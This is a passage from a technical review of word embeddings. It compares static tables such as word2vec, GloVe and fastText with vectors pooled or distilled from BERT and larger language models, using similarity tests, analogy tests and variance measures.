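| Trained BERT table (X2Static) | 0.756 | 0.760 | 0.538 | 0.432 | 0.530 | 0.603 |

Pooled BERT averages 0.543 when it uses the same layer for all tests, slightly below Sent2Vec's 0.556. Choosing the layer separately for each test, based on that test's scores, raises the average to 0.568, above Sent2Vec. The choice of layer mattered less for Bommasani and colleagues. Their BERT-large embeddings with 500,000 sentences average 0.605 over four tests with the best layer for each test and 0.599 with layer 6 throughout. Both figures are well above word2vec's 0.542.

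Whether Sent2Vec or pooled BERT scores higher also depends on RG-65, which has only 65 pairs but counts for a fifth of the average. Without it, pooled BERT with a fixed layer averages 0.505 and Sent2Vec 0.500, so the two are best treated as equal.

The trained table's lead is more secure. It scores higher than Sent2Vec on every test except RG-65, and its average without RG-65 is 0.565. Gupta and Jaggi used the same settings for all their trained tables, but they chose the settings for skip-gram, CBOW and Sent2Vec based on average scores on these same five tests, so any bias from that choice favours the older methods.

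The training text differed in one respect, because BERT was trained on 3.3 billion tokens before it was distilled, while the static models were trained on only 1.28 billion words. This probably doesn't explain much of the difference in scores. The published fastText table was trained on 12 times as much text as the skip-gram table and still has a slightly lower average, and GloVe had the most text and the lowest average. In the comparison by Bommasani and colleagues, word2vec had far more training text than BERT, about 100 billion words.

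The number of dimensions is an even less likely explanation. The 2022 team built most of their models in both 300- and 2,000-dimension versions and found no significant difference overall, although one family of weak models that rely on random vectors did benefit.

### How strong the opponents were

Better static models account for much of the disagreement. On SimLex-999, word2vec scores 0.442 in the paper by Bommasani and colleagues, while a tuned Sent2Vec scores 0.503, about the same as pooled BERT-base. On WordSim-353, Sent2Vec scores 0.741, higher than any pooled vector in either paper. The gap on SimVerb-3500 is harder to close, but the 2022 team must have had a static model that scored at least 0.40 there, since BERT's 0.40 did not rank first.

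GloVe's score on SimLex-999 varies between papers by more than most of the gains discussed here. Ethayarajh reports 0.194, Bommasani and colleagues 0.371, Gupta and Jaggi 0.376, and Mu and Viswanath 0.408 before any correction. The three higher scores are fairly close even though they don't all come from the same version of GloVe, so a different version is unlikely to explain the 0.194. BERT's scores are also low in Ethayarajh's table (0.394 on WordSim-353, compared with about 0.70 for Bommasani and colleagues), so the cause probably affected all the vectors in that table.

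Missing words could plausibly explain the lower scores. Ethayarajh took sentences from a collection of sentence similarity tests and ignored words that occurred in fewer than five different contexts, so many words in the word similarity tests may have had no BERT vector. If the scoring program gave every missing word the same stand-in vector, and GloVe was missing the same words, all the scores would fall, most of all on a test of rare words. The GloVe results roughly fit this pattern. Ethayarajh's GloVe scores are 48 percent lower on SimLex-999 and 72 percent lower on Rare Words than the figures from Gupta and Jaggi.

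Missing words explain the MEN scores less well. MEN consists mostly of everyday concrete words, yet GloVe scores 0.216 on it, while the plain skip-gram table of Xue and colleagues scores 0.74. Ethayarajh does not comment on the low scores, so this explanation remains a guess. The tables may still be ranked correctly for the words they all contained. But BERT's 0.315 on SimLex-999 is below what GloVe normally gets, so the comparison is poor evidence that BERT's vectors are better than GloVe's.

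The 2022 comparison is itself biased in favour of static models, because on each test it compares the best of 44 static models with the best of three BERT tables. If the models in each group were equally good and differed only by chance, the best of 44 would score about 2.2 standard deviations above its group's average, and the best of three only 0.85. This would give static models an advantage of about 0.03 on a test the size of SimLex-999 and about 0.04 on one the size of WordSim-353. The true effect is probably smaller, because all the models are scored on the same word pairs and tend to make the same mistakes. It could decide a close result but could not produce a gap of 20 points.

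The team also put BERT at a disadvantage by using only ten sentences, which is few for the last four layers, and by not correcting for outlier dimensions. The early papers omitted such corrections too, so all of these comparisons probably understate how well BERT's late layers perform. A fair test would have to correct GloVe's vectors as well, because they also improve with correction.

### Larger gains on similarity than on relatedness

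Although these results disagree, most show BERT's vectors doing best, relative to static ones, on tests of strict similarity. The table shows how far each set of distilled vectors scores above or below a static set.

| Comparison | WordSim-353 | SimLex-999 | SimVerb-3500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled BERT-large (layer 6) and word2vec, from Bommasani and colleagues | +0.044 | +0.070 | +0.043 |
| BERT (layer 1) and fastText, from Ethayarajh | −0.038 | +0.076 | – |
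| Pooled BERT-base (layer 3) and skip-gram, from Gupta and Jaggi | −0.037 | +0.113 | +0.117 |
| Pooled BERT-base (layer 3) and Sent2Vec, from Gupta and Jaggi | −0.064 | +0.016 | +0.059 |
| Trained BERT table and Sent2Vec, from Gupta and Jaggi | +0.019 | +0.035 | +0.102 |

In the first row, the gain on SimVerb-3500 is no larger than the gain on WordSim-353. In the other four rows, every gain on a similarity test is larger than the result on WordSim-353. The 2022 comparison is consistent with this pattern. BERT came closest to the static models on similarity tasks, and SimLex-999 was the only similarity or relatedness test on which it came first.

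The difference probably comes from what each model is trained to predict. Skip-gram with a wide window puts "coffee" and "cup" close together because they appear in the same stretch of text. BERT has to fill a particular gap. In "she spilled hot [blank] on the keyboard", "coffee" and "tea" both fit but "cup" does not, so BERT has to learn which words can replace each other. These words are usually the same kind of thing, which is the kind of similarity SimLex-999 measures.

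If this is right, a static model should also gain on similarity when its contexts become more specific. Xue and colleagues' skip-gram model did better on SimVerb-3500 with a narrower window, and the 2022 team found that grammatical contexts beat a ten-word window on similarity tests. The 2022 team also saw a related difference between BERT's layers. The last four, which are nearer to the prediction, generally did better on similarity and synonyms, and the first four did better on relatedness.

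Part of BERT's gain on SimLex-999 arises because its vectors reflect a kind of similarity closer to the one the test's raters were told to judge. The gain does not show that these vectors represent words better in every respect, and skip-gram may be better for finding words on the same topic.

### How much a difference in score means

A test is a sample of word pairs, and another sample would give a somewhat different score. For a correlation ρ measured on n pairs, an approximate 95 percent interval is

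artanh(ρ) ± 1.96 / √(n − 3)

where artanh is the inverse of the hyperbolic tangent, and applying the hyperbolic tangent to both ends turns them back into correlations. These are the intervals for some typical scores:

| Test | Pairs | Score | Approximate interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| RG-65 | 65 | 0.75 | 0.62 to 0.84 |
| WordSim-353 | 353 | 0.70 | 0.64 to 0.75 |
| SimLex-999 | 999 | 0.50 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
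| SimVerb-3500 | 3,500 | 0.40 | 0.37 to 0.43 |

The formula treats the pairs as independent, although many share a word. But much of the chance error is the same for two tables scored on the same pairs, so the difference between them is more certain than either score. Even so, RG-65 scores can hardly distinguish any of the tables discussed here. CBOW has the highest RG-65 score in Gupta and Jaggi's comparison and the lowest WordSim-353 score. The trained table's lead of 0.10 over Sent2Vec on SimVerb-3500 is far too large to be due to chance error.

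Human agreement is sometimes taken as a ceiling, and on WordSim-353 the best tables seem to have reached it. The trained BERT table scores 0.760, level with one rater's correlation with the average of the others. But a single rater has quirks and lapses that an average smooths out. If two raters correlate at r, the averages of two separate groups of k raters should correlate at about

k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

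For WordSim-353, where r = 0.61 and each group has 13 raters, this gives 0.95. Bommasani and colleagues also mention correlations above 0.95 between the published RG-65 ratings and ratings by other people. A table that scores 0.76 therefore predicts the average rating about as well as one person does, and could score much higher. A limit set by the raters does not explain why the static and distilled tables get similar scores.

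The tests also cover few words. The four that Bommasani and colleagues used contain 2,005 different words in total, and MEN contains 751. These are mostly common words, for which the choice of method matters least. The 2022 team compared 27 of their models, three of them from BERT, by computing the cosines between all pairs in a sample of words and correlating one model's cosines with another's. The average correlation was 0.44 for the 1,000 most frequent words and 0.17 for words that occurred between 100 and 500 times in the corpus. Two tables can therefore have similar scores on SimLex-999 but quite different neighbours for most words in the dictionary.

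Another complaint is that similarity scores may not predict how useful a table is, and the evidence on this is mixed. The 2022 team found that similarity scores across their 44 static models correlated strongly with scores on practical tasks such as judging the sentiment of reviews, but much less with scores on labelling tasks such as finding names in a text. Some of the 44 were poor at everything, which makes a correlation easier to find. Among good tables, the ranking on practical tasks can differ from the ranking on similarity. Gupta and Jaggi fed their tables to a small classifier for six kinds of sentence. It was right 75.3 percent of the time with Sent2Vec and 78.0 percent with a pooled BERT table, although Sent2Vec narrowly beats pooled BERT on similarity. GloVe, which had the lowest similarity average of all, reached 78.1 percent. The trained BERT table came first here too, with 79.9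 percent.

### Llama, Mistral and commercial embeddings

All of these comparisons use models from 2018 and 2019. Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025) tested larger ones in *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*. They used five open decoders with 3 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral, OLMo and OpenELM) and two commercial embedding models, OpenAI's ADA-002 and Google's Gecko, which is based on the language model PaLM 2. They compared these with word2vec, GloVe and four sentence encoders. For each of about 80,000 words, they fed a model the word alone and averaged the last-layer vectors of its subwords.

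The paper tested how clearly cosine similarity separates related words from random pairs, rather than how well it matches human ratings. The related pairs came from BATS, some linked by form and some by meaning. Word2vec, GloVe, Gecko and the sentence encoder SBERT separated the groups best. In OpenELM and ADA-002, nearly all pairs had high cosine similarity, related or not. Most of the other models also did poorly at separating pairs related by meaning from random ones. These results are in some tension with the paper's abstract, which states that large language models cluster related words more tightly.

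The method combines three choices that are known to produce poor vectors: it uses a word without a sentence, the last layer of a decoder, and a cosine with no correction for anisotropy. The results therefore don't show that Llama or Mistral encodes less about words than word2vec. ADA-002's high cosines also don't show that it orders the pairs badly, since it is among the best models in the same paper at solving analogies, which depends only on the order of the candidates.

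Mahajan and colleagues also compared the models with each other by correlating their cosine similarities for 2.1 billion word pairs. The correlations were highest among the Llama models and Mistral. SBERT, a small encoder, also correlated well with both commercial models. This may be because SBERT and the commercial models, unlike Llama and Mistral, were trained to compare texts. The comparison leaves out word2vec and GloVe because they lack many of the words.

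Ranjan's experiments with prompts use human ratings, and their best SimLex-999 score, 0.692, is far above the 0.57 that Gupta and Jaggi's best trained table reaches. But the model behind Ranjan's score was trained to compare texts, a task close to the test itself, and neither word2vec nor BERT had such training. Neither study pools the vectors of a large decoder over many sentences and compares their SimLex-999 score with that of a well-tuned static table, so the question that Bommasani and colleagues asked about BERT remains open for models of that size.

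## Scores on analogy tests

A similarity test compares two word vectors. An analogy test uses three vectors to find a fourth, so its score also depends on whether, for example, the difference between "Athens" and "Greece" resembles the difference between "Oslo" and "Norway". Static embeddings trained using BERT do very well on some analogies between word forms, such as present and past tense, but older static embeddings often beat them on factual analogies, such as those between countries and capitals. Embeddings extracted from open decoders like Llama have scored far below both, though much of the gap is probably due to the extraction method.

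### The offset method

For the question "a is to b as c is to what?", the standard method picks the word d that maximises

cos(d, c − a + b)

where each letter stands for a word's row, and a, b and c themselves do not count as answers. As an invented example, let "Athens" be (4, 0, 1), "Greece" (4, 0, 3) and "Oslo" (0, 4, 1). Then c − a + b is (0, 4, 3), and the candidates compare with it as follows.

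| Candidate | Vector | Cosine with (0, 4, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Oslo | (0, 4, 1) | 0.92 |
| Norway | (2, 3, 3) | 0.90 |
| Sweden | (1, 2, 4) | 0.87 |
| Bergen | (0, 5, 0) | 0.80 |
| Greece | (4, 0, 3) | 0.36 |

"Oslo" has the highest cosine, but the method excludes input words, so it returns "Norway". Without the offset, it would return "Bergen", the nearest neighbour of "Oslo".

If all rows have length 1, the method ranks candidates by

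cos(d, c) − cos(d, a) + cos(d, b)

so a word can win just by being very close to b or c. Researchers have proposed several variants of this method, whose usual name is 3CosAdd:

- 3CosMul maximises cos(d, c) cos(d, b) / (cos(d, a) + ε), with the cosines shifted to lie between 0 and 1 and a tiny ε to avoid division by zero. Multiplying keeps one large similarity from outweighing the others.
- 3CosAvg replaces b − a with the average difference over many pairs with the same relation, so the peculiarities of "Athens" and "Greece" matter less.
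- LRCos uses no offset. It trains a classifier to recognise words of the right kind, such as countries, and multiplies the classifier's probability for d by cos(d, c).
- Pair distance maximises cos(d − c, b − a), which compares only the directions of the two differences. In the example it wrongly picks "Sweden" (0.80) over "Norway" (0.67), because it ignores how far d is from c.

### English tables distilled from BERT

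In Ethayarajh's comparison, vectors from BERT's first layer scored highest on both analogy sets, with 0.236 on the Google set and 0.389 on MSR. GloVe scored 0.189 and 0.312, and GPT-2's last layer scored about 0.02 on both. Like the paper's similarity scores, these analogy scores are strangely low, since GloVe normally gets about 0.7 on the Google set.

Wang and colleagues, who put BERT inside skip-gram, report more plausible scores. The pooled vectors in this table are averages of BERT's last-layer states. The figures are the percentages of analogy questions answered correctly using 3CosAdd.

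| Table | MSR (word forms) | Google (mixed) |
|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | 30.6 | 46.7 |
| CBOW | 44.0 | 49.9 |
| fastText | 53.2 | 72.7 |
| GloVe | 61.4 | 71.7 |
| BERT-base input embeddings | 52.7 | 50.5 |
| Pooled BERT-base | 62.2 | 59.4 |
| Skip-gram trained with BERT | 57.3 | 75.8 |

Pooled BERT vectors score slightly higher than GloVe on MSR but 12 points lower on the Google set, where 45 percent of the questions are semantic. BERT's input embeddings alone score 52.7 on MSR, so much of what the pooled vectors encode about word forms is present before any layer processes a sentence.

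The embedding table trained with BERT scores 4.9 points below pooled BERT on MSR and 16.4 points above it on the Google set. If it were also 4.9 points behind on the Google questions about word forms, it would have to lead by about 42 points on the semantic ones. The semantic lead may be smaller than that, but the overall lead on the Google set probably comes mostly from questions about facts such as capitals.

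Vulić and colleagues used the balanced BATS set and searched for each answer among 100,000 words. With 100 sentences per word, BERT's input embeddings scored 0.220. The score rose to 0.293 at layers 2 and 4, fell to 0.171 at layer 9 and recovered to 0.229 at layer 12. Averaging layers from the bottom up kept improving the score as higher layers were added, unlike on English word similarity. Higher layers therefore seem to help with analogies when averaged with lower ones, even though they do worse alone. The best averages beat fastText, but the two models were trained on different text, so the method may not be the reason.

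### Word forms and facts in Turkish and Hungarian

Turkish and Hungarian express much of their grammar through suffixes, which makes them a good test of how well static embeddings represent word forms. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of Static Word Embeddings for Turkish*, Sarıtaş, Öz and Güngör (2024) tested embeddings on 29,364 questions about suffixes and 3,296 about meaning. One suffix question is "*git* (go) is to *gider* (he or she goes) as *gel* (come) is to what?", and the answer is *gelir*. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, which gives a question 1 point if the right answer comes first, 1/2 if second and so on, and nothing if it is not in the top ten.

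| Turkish table | Verb suffixes | Noun suffixes | Semantic relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | 0.609 | 0.329 | 0.551 |
| CBOW | 0.612 | 0.380 | 0.414 |
| fastText | 0.697 | 0.371 | 0.303 |
| GloVe | 0.549 | 0.144 | 0.460 |
| Trained BERT table (X2Static) | 0.771 | 0.499 | 0.391 |
| Pooled BERT | 0.038 | 0.036 | 0.034 |

The trained BERT table is clearly best on suffixes, while skip-gram is best on semantic relations such as capitals, currencies and kinship. FastText's word pieces help with verb suffixes but may also give similar vectors to words that only look alike. Only pooled BERT has a lower semantic score than FastText. The Turkish BERT model had about three times as much training text as the older tables, which may have helped the trained BERT table with suffixes, but its semantic score is still lower than skip-gram's despite this advantage.

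Gedeon (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Static Word Embeddings for Hungarian*, reports the same measure for 14 separate relations, including these:

| Hungarian relation | fastText | word2vec | Trained BERT table | Pooled BERT | Isolated words, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of the world | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Currencies | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Family | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
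| Opposites | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Comparatives | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Past tense | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| Noun plurals | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Verb plurals | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Average of all 14 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.28 |

The trained BERT table's advantage on word forms is narrower here. It beats fastText on comparatives, past tense and verb plurals, but fastText does better on noun plurals, superlatives, adverbs and participles, and is far ahead on capitals. The training text may explain why fastText is strong on facts in Hungarian and weak in Turkish. The Hungarian fastText table comes from Wikipedia and web text, and Wikipedia is likely to mention countries alongside their capitals. The word2vec table comes from other corpora. All the older tables in the Turkish study used the same training text,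 so that study gives a better comparison of the methods themselves.

World capitals also make up 45 percent of the Hungarian questions. fastText scores 0.77 and the trained BERT table 0.58 when every question counts equally. The gap narrows to 0.71 against 0.60 when every relation counts equally.

Both studies report very low scores for pooled vectors, and in Hungarian even vectors made from isolated words scored higher on nine relations. This contradicts the English results, but the two studies may not have used the same kind of pooling. Gedeon says the pooled vectors contain the whole context and not just the word, and Sarıtaş and colleagues attribute their near-zero scores to treating everything in a paragraph as related to the word. If the averages included the hidden states of other words, these scores are weak evidence about how well averaging a word's own states works.

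### Large models on BATS

Mahajan and colleagues tested all five methods on BATS, excluding the input words and choosing answers from a list of about 80,000 words. The table shows the share of correct answers for 12 of their 13 models. SBERT, USE and SimCSE are sentence encoders.

| Model | 3CosAdd | 3CosAvg | 3CosMul | LRCos | Pair distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADA-002 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
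| Gecko (PaLM 2) | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| GloVe | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| word2vec | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| SBERT | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| USE | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| Llama 2 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| OLMo | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Mistral | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
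| SimCSE | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| OpenELM | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The choice of method changes the ranking. ADA-002 ranks first with 3CosAdd but sixth with LRCos. Switching from 3CosAdd to LRCos doubles SBERT's score and more than doubles USE's. LRCos only requires that a classifier can pick out words of the right kind and that the answer lies close to c, not that different pairs have parallel vector differences. SBERT's vectors therefore encode much more about these relations than 3CosAdd can extract.

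Only the two commercial embedding models support the abstract's claim that large language models do better on analogies. All five open decoders score below word2vec and GloVe with every method. These low scores are weak evidence that models like Llama don't represent the relations as offsets, because the experiment uses the same isolated-word, last-layer vectors as the paper's similarity comparison. In b − a + c, subtracting a cancels the large coordinates that all the word vectors share, but adding c restores them.

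The scores also suggest that the extraction method may be responsible for the poor results. SimCSE, an encoder, scores about as low as the worst decoder. Llama 3 gets a third of Llama 2's score, although it is the newer and stronger model.

### Better offsets in a subspace of Llama 2

Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, took hidden states from various layers of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, one of the models in the BATS comparison. They put a fixed phrase before each word, such as "She travelled to" before "Athens", and used the hidden state at the word's last token.

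Their main idea was to remove information that has nothing to do with the relation. A hidden state encodes a word's spelling and grammatical form along with its meaning, and all of it enters the subtraction. Earlier work had identified attention heads that copy the meaning of an earlier word and others that copy its exact tokens. A head reads from a hidden state through one matrix, V, and writes its result through another, O, so the product OV determines what information it passes on. Feucht and colleagues added up these products for the 80 strongest meaning-copying heads:

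L = Σ O(h) V(h)

Multiplying every hidden state by L before doing the arithmetic raised accuracy to 80 percent, from 47 percent with the raw hidden states. On capitals, the arithmetic did as well as Llama 2 itself when prompted with five examples.

The heads that copy meaning work best for semantic relations, while those that copy tokens work best for changes of spelling, such as "quick" to "quickly". Either set works for noun plurals, but only the token-copying heads work for verb forms such as "search" and "searches". Keeping only the 256 strongest of L's 4,096 directions did not hurt the results.

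Without the introductory phrase, scores on currency analogies fell sharply, perhaps because a word like "real" is hard to recognize as a currency on its own. Scores on common capitals rose slightly. Feeding in isolated words therefore does not always lower scores, and the choice of layer and subspace can matter more.

These percentages are not comparable with the BATS scores. Feucht and colleagues searched only among the words in each relation, which for the currency questions means 30 countries and their currencies instead of 80,000 words. That makes the task much easier, but they also did not exclude the input words, which makes it harder. The 47 and 80 percent figures can be compared with each other because they come from the same setup. The difference between them shows that a model can contain offset structure that its raw vectors partly obscure.

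*ICA Lens* (2026) shows how spelling can interfere with analogies in the input embeddings of Qwen 3.5 2B. It splits each embedding into components that researchers can label. "King" and "queen" share a component for royalty, but "queen" also has components for women and the letter Q, and "king" has one for the letter K. Subtracting "king" from "queen" therefore gives a mixture of gender and spelling, and the spelling part doesn't help get from "man" to "woman".

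### Objections to analogy tests

The usual criticism is that excluding the input words from the possible answers hides failures. According to *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), the offset method often returns b or c when they are not excluded. This happens when a and b are close together, because c − a + b then hardly differs from c. If c is excluded, the method may return the correct word simply because it is the next closest.

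Some analogies hold even when the inputs are kept among the candidate answers. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) found such additive analogies between sentences like "the actor will see the chef", in language models of up to 20 billion parameters and in embedding models. In the encoder ModernBERT, the offsets for the same change of subject had an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.89.

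Their explanation is that a sentence's vector is approximately a sum with one term for each word in its role:

h = Σ W(word, role) + constant

Replacing "actor" with "linguist" as the subject of a fixed sentence pattern changes one term, and the other terms cancel in the subtraction. This would explain analogies about capitals only if the vector for "Athens" were also a sum of separate parts, one for Greece and one for being a capital.

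Another objection is that the method favours words that are already similar. *FrameNet Semantic Role Classification by Analogy* (2026) cites 2017 work that found offset methods depend on how similar the words are and argued against using analogy sets to judge embedding quality. The pair distance column supports this objection. When only the direction of the difference counts, GloVe falls from 0.35 to 0.15 and ADA-002 from 0.41 to 0.23. That measure is too strict, as the "Sweden" example showed, so the fall overstates the problem. A better check would count the cases where the right answer is already the nearest neighbour of b or c, and subtract them.

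Some relations cannot be constant offsets. If "wish" is the opposite of "regret", then "regret" is also the opposite of "wish", so the offset r would have to equal −r, which is possible only if r is zero. Relations that map many words to one have a similar problem. If the same offset led from both "remember" and "rabbit" to their first letter, R, the two words would need identical vectors. BATS includes synonyms and opposites, so part of every model's shortfall there comes from the test's assumption of a constant offset, regardless of what the model encodes.

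One objection to the offset rule is that people don't complete analogies this way. Work from 2020 found that simple similarity often predicted people's answers better. Liu, Marjieh and Zhu (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, reply that people may be bad at writing analogies. On the same problems, language models' answers got better ratings than people's and fitted the offset rule more closely. Adjusting GloVe to follow the rule better also improved its predictions of human ratings. These results support the offset rule as a description of good analogies, but they don't remove the problems with the tests.

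Low scores are also open to doubt, because a model can represent a relation without a constant offset. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) uses the BATS relations to test whether multiplying a word's middle-layer state by a matrix can produce its partner, which allows the offset to differ from word to word.

Cowley, Lau and colleagues (*How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, 2026) found structure that does not require any shared direction. They made vectors for 18 water words and for temperatures from −20 to 110 °C in Gemma 2, a small decoder from Google. Each vector was the average of the model's hidden states over texts about the concept, minus the average over other texts. The step from "icy water" to "boiling water" should match the step from 1 °C to 100 °C, but the average cosine between such pairs of steps was only 0.07, so the offset method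 would fail on these analogies.

The distances between pairs of water steps had a correlation of 0.62 with the distances between the corresponding pairs of temperature steps, compared with an average of 0.31 for shuffled labels. Water steps that resemble each other thus tend to correspond to temperature steps that resemble each other, although the two groups point in nearly unrelated directions.

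## How much of a word's variation a single vector captures

Similarity and analogy tests compare the rows of a table with one another, so they don't measure how well a row stands in for the contextual vectors it replaces. In the best-known result on this, Ethayarajh reported that a static embedding explains less than 5 percent of the variance in a word's contextual vectors. That figure probably describes how a word's occurrences scatter around their mean rather than how much the mean captures. If pooled vectors missed 95 percent of what a model encodes about words, their good similarity scores would be hard to explain. Measured more directly, the word alone accounts for roughly 19 to 38 percent of the variation in the last layer of some small decoders.

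### Self-similarity and maximum explainable variance

Ethayarajh ran ELMo, BERT-base and GPT-2 on sentences from the SemEval similarity tests of 2012 to 2016 because the same words appear in different sentences in those tests.

The first measure, self-similarity, is the average cosine between a word's vectors in different sentences:

S(w) = (1 / (n² − n)) Σ cos(h(j), h(k))

Here n is the number of occurrences, h(j) is the hidden state of occurrence j at one layer, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different occurrences. If context had no effect on the hidden states, S would be 1.

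The second is maximum explainable variance. It starts from a matrix with one row per occurrence of the word and uses the matrix's singular values σ(1), σ(2) and so on, from largest to smallest:

MEV(w) = σ(1)² / Σ σ(i)²

The denominator is the total squared length of all the rows. The numerator is the largest part of that total that lies along any single direction. A word with the same vector in every sentence has an MEV of 1, or 100 percent.

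To correct for anisotropy, Ethayarajh subtracted a baseline from each measure. For self-similarity, the baseline is the average cosine similarity between random words. For MEV, it is the share of variance that one direction explains among 1,000 random occurrences of different words.

Adjusted self-similarity falls from layer to layer in all three models. It is 1 in ELMo's input layer, which uses no context, and near 0 in GPT-2's last layer, where two occurrences of a word are hardly more alike than two random words. Words such as "the", "of" and "to" have the lowest values. They have few dictionary senses but occur in every kind of sentence.

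Adjusted MEV stays below 5 percent in every layer of every model. Even the unadjusted average is below 5 percent in ELMo and BERT, but it is around 30 percent in layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2. Ethayarajh concluded that static embeddings would be a poor replacement for contextual ones even in the best case. The summary on the Stanford AI Lab blog repeats the 5 percent figure and the conclusion.

### Why the figure does not fit the formula

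The two measures are closely linked, and the reported values contradict that link. The following derivation is not in the paper. Take n vectors of length 1 with an average cosine of s between different vectors. The squared length of their mean is

‖mean‖² = s + (1 − s) / n

The direction of the mean captures at least this share of the total squared length, and the best direction captures at least as much. So MEV, as printed, can't be lower than self-similarity. If the vectors differ in length, the same bound holds for an average cosine that gives longer vectors more weight.

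In layers 2 to 8 of GPT-2, random words have an average cosine of about 0.6, and occurrences of the same word are more alike than that, so the formula should give at least 60 percent, twice the reported figure. In layer 11 of BERT, Timkey and van Schijndel measured an average cosine of 0.506 between random tokens, so the formula should give at least about 50 percent, but the reported figure is less than 5 percent. The case is clearest in ELMo's input layer, where every occurrence of a word has the same vector, so the formula gives exactly 100 percent.

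One likely explanation is that the calculation subtracted each word's mean before looking for the best direction. Standard software for principal component analysis does this automatically. An example shows how much it matters. Imagine a word with 40 occurrences, whose vectors have 21 coordinates. The first coordinate is always 3. Of the other 20, one is either 1 or −1 and the rest are 0, and each of the 40 possibilities occurs once:

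(3, ±e(i)) for i = 1 to 20

where e(i) has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Each vector has a squared length of 10. The mean is (3, 0, ..., 0), with a squared length of 9, so it accounts for 90 percent of the total. The average cosine between different occurrences is 0.897.

After subtracting the mean, only the vectors ±e(i) remain. They spread evenly over 20 directions, so the best direction captures 5 percent of the remaining variation. This figure does not measure the share that a static embedding explains, because the static embedding is the mean that was subtracted.

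GPT-2's 30 percent also fits this explanation better than it fits the printed formula. GPT-2 gives the first token of a text a huge vector, almost regardless of which token it is. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a single component holds 96.66 percent of the variance in GPT-2's hidden states, but only 3.89 percent when the first position of each text is left out. A word that sometimes begins a sentence would therefore have an MEV near 100 percent even after centring, while other words would have a few percent. The average over both kinds of word could well be 30 percent. Under the printed formula, even words that never begin a sentence would have at least 60 percent.

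The reported average is possible only if it comes mostly from frequent words. For a word with n occurrences, the best direction always captures at least 1/n of the total, or 1/(n − 1) after centring. A word with 20 or fewer sentences therefore can't score below 5 percent, and the paper includes words with as few as five. The paper's similarity scores are also hard to reconcile with centring. In the example, every direction that remains after centring is at right angles to the mean, and a table of such directions would be unlikely to beat GloVe on SimLex-999. Perhaps the paper centred the vectors only when it calculated the percentages.

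A low MEV after centring does support another of Ethayarajh's conclusions, that BERT does not simply assign each word one of a few sense vectors. If "suit" had only three possible vectors, the centred vectors would lie in a plane, and the best direction would explain at least half of the variance. In general, with k possible vectors, the best direction explains at least 1/(k − 1) of the variance. An average MEV below 5 percent would require at least 22 vectors for a typical word, far more than the number of senses most words have.

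### Subtracting one percentage from another

The baseline adjustment would be misleading even with uncentred vectors. Suppose a layer's vectors have an average squared length of 100, with 90 from a part that all vectors share, 5 from the word and 5 from the sentence. Suppose also that the word and sentence parts are spread over many directions. For one word's occurrences, MEV is about 95 percent, because the best direction captures both the shared part and the word's own part. For random occurrences of different words, it is about 90 percent. Subtracting this baseline gives an adjusted figure of about 5 percent.

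Removing the shared part is reasonable because it carries no information about the word, but it should be removed from the vectors before computing a percentage. That leaves 5 for the word and 5 for the sentence, so the word's mean accounts for 50 percent of what remains. Ethayarajh also notes that many words have an unadjusted MEV below the baseline, which makes their adjusted MEV negative. Adjusted MEV is therefore not a share of variance, since a share can't be negative.

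### Splitting the variance between and within words

A better question is how much of the variation among all hidden states in a layer comes from differences between words. Let μ be the mean of all occurrences and μ(w) the mean of the occurrences of word w. Averaged over all occurrences,

‖h − μ‖² = ‖μ(w) − μ‖² + ‖h − μ(w)‖²

The first term on the right is the between-word variance and the second is the within-word variance. The between-word share of the total is the R² from predicting every hidden state with its word's mean, which is the highest R² possible for a table with one row per word.

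The share of variance that word identity accounts for can't be calculated from a single word. Suppose a second word has the same 40 vectors as the word above, except that their first coordinate is −3 instead of 3. The between-word variance is 9 and the within-word variance is 1, so word identity accounts for 90 percent of the total. If the second word's first coordinate is also 3, the two words have the same mean and word identity accounts for none of the variance. Each word's uncentred MEV is 90 percent in both cases.

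Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance*, applied this split to BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, each in two sizes. They grouped about 12 million hidden states from 739,106 sentences of fiction by token. In each model, the within-token share of the variance grows with depth. The part common to all vectors also makes up a larger share of their total squared length in deeper layers.

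They also looked at tokens one by one. For a single token, the average squared length of its vectors equals the squared length of their mean plus their variance around it. These are two examples from layer 6 of BERT-base:

| Token | Average squared length | Squared length of the mean | Variance around the mean | Share held by the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| once | 494.1 | 239.9 | 254.2 | 49% |
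| winked | 485.6 | 404.5 | 81.1 | 83% |

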